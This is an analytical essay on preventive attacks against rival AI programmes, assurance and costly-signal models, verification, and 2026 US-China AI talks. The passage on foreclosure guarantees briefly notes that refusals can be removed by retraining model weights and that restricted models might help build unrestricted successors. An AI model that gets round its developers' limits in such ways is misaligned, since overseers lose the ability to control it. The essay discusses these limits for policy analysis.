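A treaty that all the major powers had accepted would greatly improve the moral case for force. McMahan thinks people can become liable to preventive attack through an earlier offence that increases the danger they pose. His example is Iraq, which promised after the Gulf War to give up its weapons of mass destruction. If it had kept a large arsenal, it would have been breaking that promise and endangering its neighbours, and the two wrongs together might have justified force that neither could justify alone. A government that secretly trained a model the treaty banned would be in a similar position, and it could not claim that every other state was free to do the same.

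Under a treaty, inspectors could also measure a project against a limit that its owners had accepted and that applied equally to every member. Refusing to admit inspectors would itself be a breach, although Iran's example shows that a country may also refuse because it fears giving targets to its enemies.

The law would change less, because a breach usually lets the other parties suspend the treaty, demand compensation or go to the UN Security Council, but does not let them attack. If a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. The drafters would therefore need to leave decisions about force to the Council, where an accused permanent member could veto it, or have the parties consent in advance to force on their own territory.

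Advance consent has a precedent. Members of the African Union have given it the right to intervene in a member state in response to genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Buchanan and Keohane (2011), in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, proposed that vulnerable democracies could authorise outside intervention before a crisis. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid if the government objects at the time. China and the United States would be much more reluctant to sign such an agreement than a weak state that wants protection, and either could withdraw its consent before any bombing began.

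Even clear consent would not make every attack right. If a nuclear power broke the treaty, bombing it could start a nuclear war, and most of the people killed would have had no say in the breach. The other members would have a just complaint against that country's government, but they would still have to show that an attack would do less harm than the forbidden model.

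## How can a state reassure rivals who fear its AI?

A frightened government might attack a rival's AI even if the attack were illegal and likely to gain it only a few months. A state that is ahead in AI therefore has a selfish reason to care about its rivals' fears. It can try to make an attack harder, threaten to retaliate, or give its rivals less to fear.

*Assurance* is a promise not to use one's own AI lead to threaten a rival's survival. Patell and Guest call this "restraint", but it is different from refraining from attacking another state's AI. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries because it currently leads, though much of their reasoning would apply to any leading state.

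### Protect, threaten or reassure?

Karl Mueller sorts the leader's options into three strategies in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

A leading state that chooses to *protect* its AI can hide or harden its data centres, defend them against missiles, and keep spare capacity at home or in allied countries, so that rivals expect an attack to fail. It pays for most of this in advance, and the precautions may slow its research. An attacker can still target whatever remains exposed, such as power lines or staff. A low chance of success also deters rivals only if an attack is expensive, and a cyberattack may cost very little. Mueller counts striking the rival's weapons first as a form of protection, but such a strike between the United States and China could start a major war.

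A leader that *threatens* its rivals relies on retaliation. This may be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for forces meant to deter China. Threats work best against a missile attack on American data centres, because the United States would know who launched it. They work less well against sabotage that the victim cannot trace or that is too small to make nuclear retaliation believable. Threatening to hit the attacker's AI in return may not deter an attack either, because a state that is losing the race might willingly lose its own weaker programme to wreck the leader's.

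A state that leads in AI can try to reassure its rivals by making peace more attractive to them. In Mueller's example, Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 partly because its situation looked desperate without one. The leading state could share technology, open its programme to outsiders, or even leave its data centres vulnerable so that rivals could punish it for misbehaving. But reputations change slowly, and a suspicious government can nearly always find a speech or an action that confirms its suspicions. The leading state can also withdraw any benefits it has offered.

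The strategies partly conflict. A government cannot both fortify its data centres and leave them open to attack to reassure rivals, and technology that reassures a rival may also strengthen it. Some measures, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace a cyberattack, help without frightening anyone. Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that Washington could make itself heard over AI companies that want to impress investors. Washington does not seem to be trying, since President Trump talks of dominating the future.

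### Why a costly gesture is not enough

An aggressive government would promise to behave well just as readily as a peaceful one, which is the commitment problem again. So Patell and Guest look at *costly signals*, actions that carry a cost for the government taking them. In their model, the leader will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival must decide whether to attack first without knowing whether the leader is peaceful or aggressive.

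Suppose, for illustration, that a war would cost each side 20, and that dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a peaceful one. The leader tries to prove its good intentions with a *sunk cost*, money it cannot get back whatever it does later. A peaceful leader would pay up to 20, the amount it saves by avoiding a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because it would also gain 100 from dominating its rival.

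An aggressive leader would therefore match any sum a peaceful one would pay, so the rival learns nothing from a payment of 15. A payment of 130 would be convincing, but neither kind of leader would make it.

Sunk costs can work better for threats than for assurances. A government that mobilises its army over a dispute shows that it cares about the outcome, because one that cared less might not bother. But a dishonest government has more to gain than an honest one from having its assurances believed, so it will accept higher sunk costs to make them convincing.

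A leader can instead *tie its hands* by accepting a penalty that it suffers only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive leader that gains 100 from domination will still break its promise if the penalty is 60. The penalty works only if it is at least as large as the gain, and in practice it should be larger to leave no doubt. Both kinds of leader might accept such a penalty, so the rival would still not know which kind it faced. But it would no longer need to know, because even an aggressive leader would lose by breaking its promise.

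Patell and Guest find one exception in which a penalty reveals the leader's intentions. An aggressive leader may fear that if it doesn't use its advantage, the rival will catch up and threaten it. If it expects to lose more than 20 that way, and the penalty is above 120, it would rather fight at once than accept the penalty. A peaceful leader would still accept, so a refusal would show that the leader is aggressive.

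Such a large penalty has no obvious source. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments could do little to a state that had become far stronger than all of them. The leader might still dislike being seen as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough.

| Type of signal | When the leader pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
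|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow published rules | An aggressive leader would pay more than a peaceful one |
| Instalments | Over time, whatever it does later | Funding that research every year | An aggressive leader would keep paying until it could dominate |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public promise | The penalty is probably much smaller than the gain |
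| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Valuable assets that a third country holds | The assets must be worth as much as domination |

### What if the leader changes?

Advanced AI makes all these signals less convincing in two ways. Patell and Guest call the first the *power-shift problem*. A signal has to remain convincing when the leader is much stronger, but a cost that hurts today may be trivial by then. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of what the American economy produces in a year. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be about 0.3%. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of what the United States would do once nobody could stop it.

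The *type-shift problem* is that a peaceful government may become an aggressive one. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders already in office may grow more ambitious as domination comes within reach. A Chinese official who fully trusted the current American president would still have to guess about the next one.

Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival could tolerate. Let *p* be the chance that a peaceful leader has turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage, *V* the rival's loss if the leader dominates it, and *c* the rival's loss from a war now. The rival loses *p* × *V* on average if it holds back and *c* for certain if it attacks, so it holds back only if *p* is at most *c* / *V*.

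If a rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 20%. A rival that put the chance of a change at 15% would expect to lose 15 by waiting, so it would hold back, but at 30% it would expect to lose 30 and would attack. The limit falls the worse domination seems compared with war. A government that thought domination 50 times worse would attack if it put the chance above 2%.

Patell and Guest's formula assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage and that an attack would certainly prevent it. Only the first row of the table follows this formula. The other rows extend it by dropping these assumptions.

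| What the rival believes | It holds back if the chance of aggression is at most |
|---|---|
| The advantage is certain, and an attack would prevent it | 20% |
| The advantage has a 25% chance, and an attack would prevent it | 80% |
| The advantage is certain, but an attack has only a 50% chance of preventing it | 40% |
| The advantage has a 25% chance, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing it | 100%, so it never attacks |

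If a decisive advantage has only a 25% chance, the rival's average loss from waiting is 0.25 × *p* × 100, which is more than the 20 it would lose in a war only if *p* is above 80%. If an attack works only half the time, the attacker loses 20 in the war and still faces half the original danger.

A rival's view of the technology can therefore matter as much as its trust in the leader. Delaney puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50%, which would make the limit less than 40% if an attack were sure to work. His reader who put the chance below 10% would never attack on these numbers, even if he were certain that the leader was aggressive. Patell and Guest likewise conclude that assurances do not have to remove all doubt. Assurances may not have to be permanent either, because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs protection only until then.

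### Taking the option away

A state that leads in AI could also make itself unable to dominate its rivals, a commitment Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build only AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or systems that refuse to help subjugate another country even if the government orders them to. If its rivals were sure the guarantee would hold, they would have no reason to attack out of fear of domination.

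Nobody knows how to make such a guarantee reliable. Users keep finding ways to make AI systems do things their developers tried to prevent. An AI that only helped with ordinary science might still make a discovery that led to a new weapon, which would work without the AI. A restricted model might also help build an unrestricted successor. Developers could try to make every model pass its limits on to the next, but that might make their mistakes permanent and stop them from correcting a dangerous model.

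Patell and Guest describe more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. One is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack. Its owner might fool its detection system into registering an attack that had not happened, or an enemy might fool it into missing a real one. A missile that switched itself off over a particular country would be simpler, since it would only have to determine its location. But such limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the arsenal.

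Another possibility is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips would never have to be returned. But the host would have to act before American forces could recover them, and would have to protect them from everyone else. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that attacks by others are a serious risk.

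A penalty could also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant's complaint would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. A similar mechanism might cut power to a country's military data centres if that country struck first. But a false alarm, which a rival might try to cause, could cut power to the data centres of a country that had done nothing wrong.

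### What could Washington do sooner?

Patell and Guest also suggest milder steps that need no new inventions. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. The Defense Department could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons that AI helped design.

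Congress could also require its approval for any first strike. Presidents have often ordered limited attacks without that approval, and the Trump administration maintained that it did not need it to bomb Iran in 2025. A new law would have to be worded to cover AI-assisted attacks, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 bill, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Covert operations would need separate rules, because a president can sometimes limit notice of them to eight members of Congress.

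None of these steps would convince a determined sceptic on its own, but Patell and Guest hope that several together would be more convincing. Some could backfire. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for AI superweapons, China might conclude that the United States was about to acquire them.

Rules that bind only the government might not be enough to reassure rivals, because private companies are building the technology. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. A Chinese government that sees American companies this way would want to know what they are doing as well as what the Pentagon has promised.

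### Can a rival check the promise?

To trust a guarantee about American AI, China would have to believe that the systems it knew about were safe and that there were no dangerous ones it did not know about. Both are difficult to verify.

A developer could let inspectors watch a model refuse to help with an attack. But anyone who has the model's weights can remove the refusal with a little more training, so inspectors would also need to know that nobody had altered the model after they left. A closer inspection might reveal how to build such a model, which American companies want to keep from China.

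To rule out a secret AI project, inspectors might have to track most of the advanced chips in the United States. Even if they found no hidden data centre, they could not be sure that none existed. Inspections could also help China choose targets, and Iran complains that visits to its nuclear sites help its enemies in this way.

A partial check may be enough to reassure a rival, even though nobody can fully check an assurance. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States has a secret project to dominate it, and would attack if its estimate were above 20%. Inspectors would find such a project 70% of the time. If they search and find nothing, China should lower its estimate to about 11%, well below the level at which it would attack. This works only if China trusts the inspectors and already knows roughly how likely they are to miss something.

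### Do assurances concede too much?

Many Americans would ask why their country should give up any advantage to make an adversary feel safer. Patell and Guest answer that doing so would benefit the United States, because a war with China would be terrible even if America won. The United States would give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. This has some precedent. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

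This answer works well for a promise not to conquer or destroy other countries, since a government with no such plans gives up little by making it. It is weaker for the more ambitious guarantees. Chips in a foreign country could end up with people who would misuse them, and limits on what AI may research could slow work on medicine as well as weapons.

Rivals might also keep asking for more. If China learned that Washington would make concessions to avoid a preventive attack, it could claim to be frightened until it got concessions on Taiwan. Patell and Guest recognise the general danger and want to limit assurances to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but they leave open how to do so and how China could give similar assurances. Americans would probably find the policy easier to accept if China did give them, and would need them if China took the lead.

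### Resilience, riding out and slowing down

Assurances would matter less if no state expected a sudden defeat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from February 2026, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country complete control. He worries more about a growing series of smaller disasters, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, which bombing another country's data centres would not prevent.

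He proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM and its threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents. These preparations would include spreading out and defending data centres and keeping the ability to retaliate against anyone who attacked them.

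Mazarr wants each country to promise not to attack the other's AI, while Patell and Guest want the leading country to promise not to misuse its own. A country that trusted its rival not to attack could still fear what that rival would do with the finished technology. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not overcome the lack of trust, so he relies mainly on resilience.

His plan depends heavily on gradual progress. He concedes that the danger could change if one side foresaw a single threshold that meant strategic defeat. His measures also conflict with one another, as Mueller's do. If both countries hide and disperse their data centres, each will find it harder to learn what the other is doing. If both invest heavily to avoid falling behind, the race continues. But better hospitals, power grids and computer security would threaten nobody and would be useful whether AI progress is fast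 or slow.

Patell and Guest list two other short works from early 2026 on restraint and related ideas. Frelinger and Mueller's *Navigating the AGI Transition* calls for a "rideout" strategy, and Lonergan and Jensen's *AI and Grand Strategy* is subtitled "The Case for Restraint". In nuclear planning, forces that can ride out an attack give a state a second-strike capability. A similar ability to withstand a rival's AI lead could reassure a weaker state more than any promise, because it would not have to trust its rival. The United States could encourage this confidence in China by not threatening China's nuclear deterrent. For example, it could limit its use of AI to hunt Chinese submarines, though such a limit would be hard to check.

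The two countries could also slow down together. If neither built a system that could dominate the other, neither would need to promise not to use one. Slowing down would also ease the fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, which no promise of good behaviour can remove. But the leader would give up more by slowing down than by offering assurances, and both sides would still need a way to catch cheating. If the United States paused alone, China could close much of the gap.

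Special hardware might let countries limit what their chips can do and prove to others that they have done so. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. For now the main obstacle is political. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

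### What have the United States and China agreed?

The US and Chinese governments have started with much smaller steps. Their teams discussed AI in September 2026 during wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

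The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China calls them the AI Dialogue, and its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The statements did not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Each government would first need to require its companies to report such events, and the two would have to agree on how serious an event must be to count. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

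Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington could quickly tell Beijing it was an accident and help stop them. China might not believe it, but silence would look worse. The channel would do much less to ease the fear of domination, because assurances given through it cannot bind a future president. Patell and Guest see regular diplomacy as a way to negotiate stronger commitments and to notice when a government's intentions are changing.

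Before travelling to China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance their dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The same day, Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported that Xi had asked for American cooperation to keep AI under human control and that Trump had rejected worldwide regulation. The two leaders also agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability" in their relations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

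The formal exchange was a separate meeting. In November, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th, which would meet the deadline they had set in September. The report came out before the meeting was due, so it doesn't show that the exchange took place.
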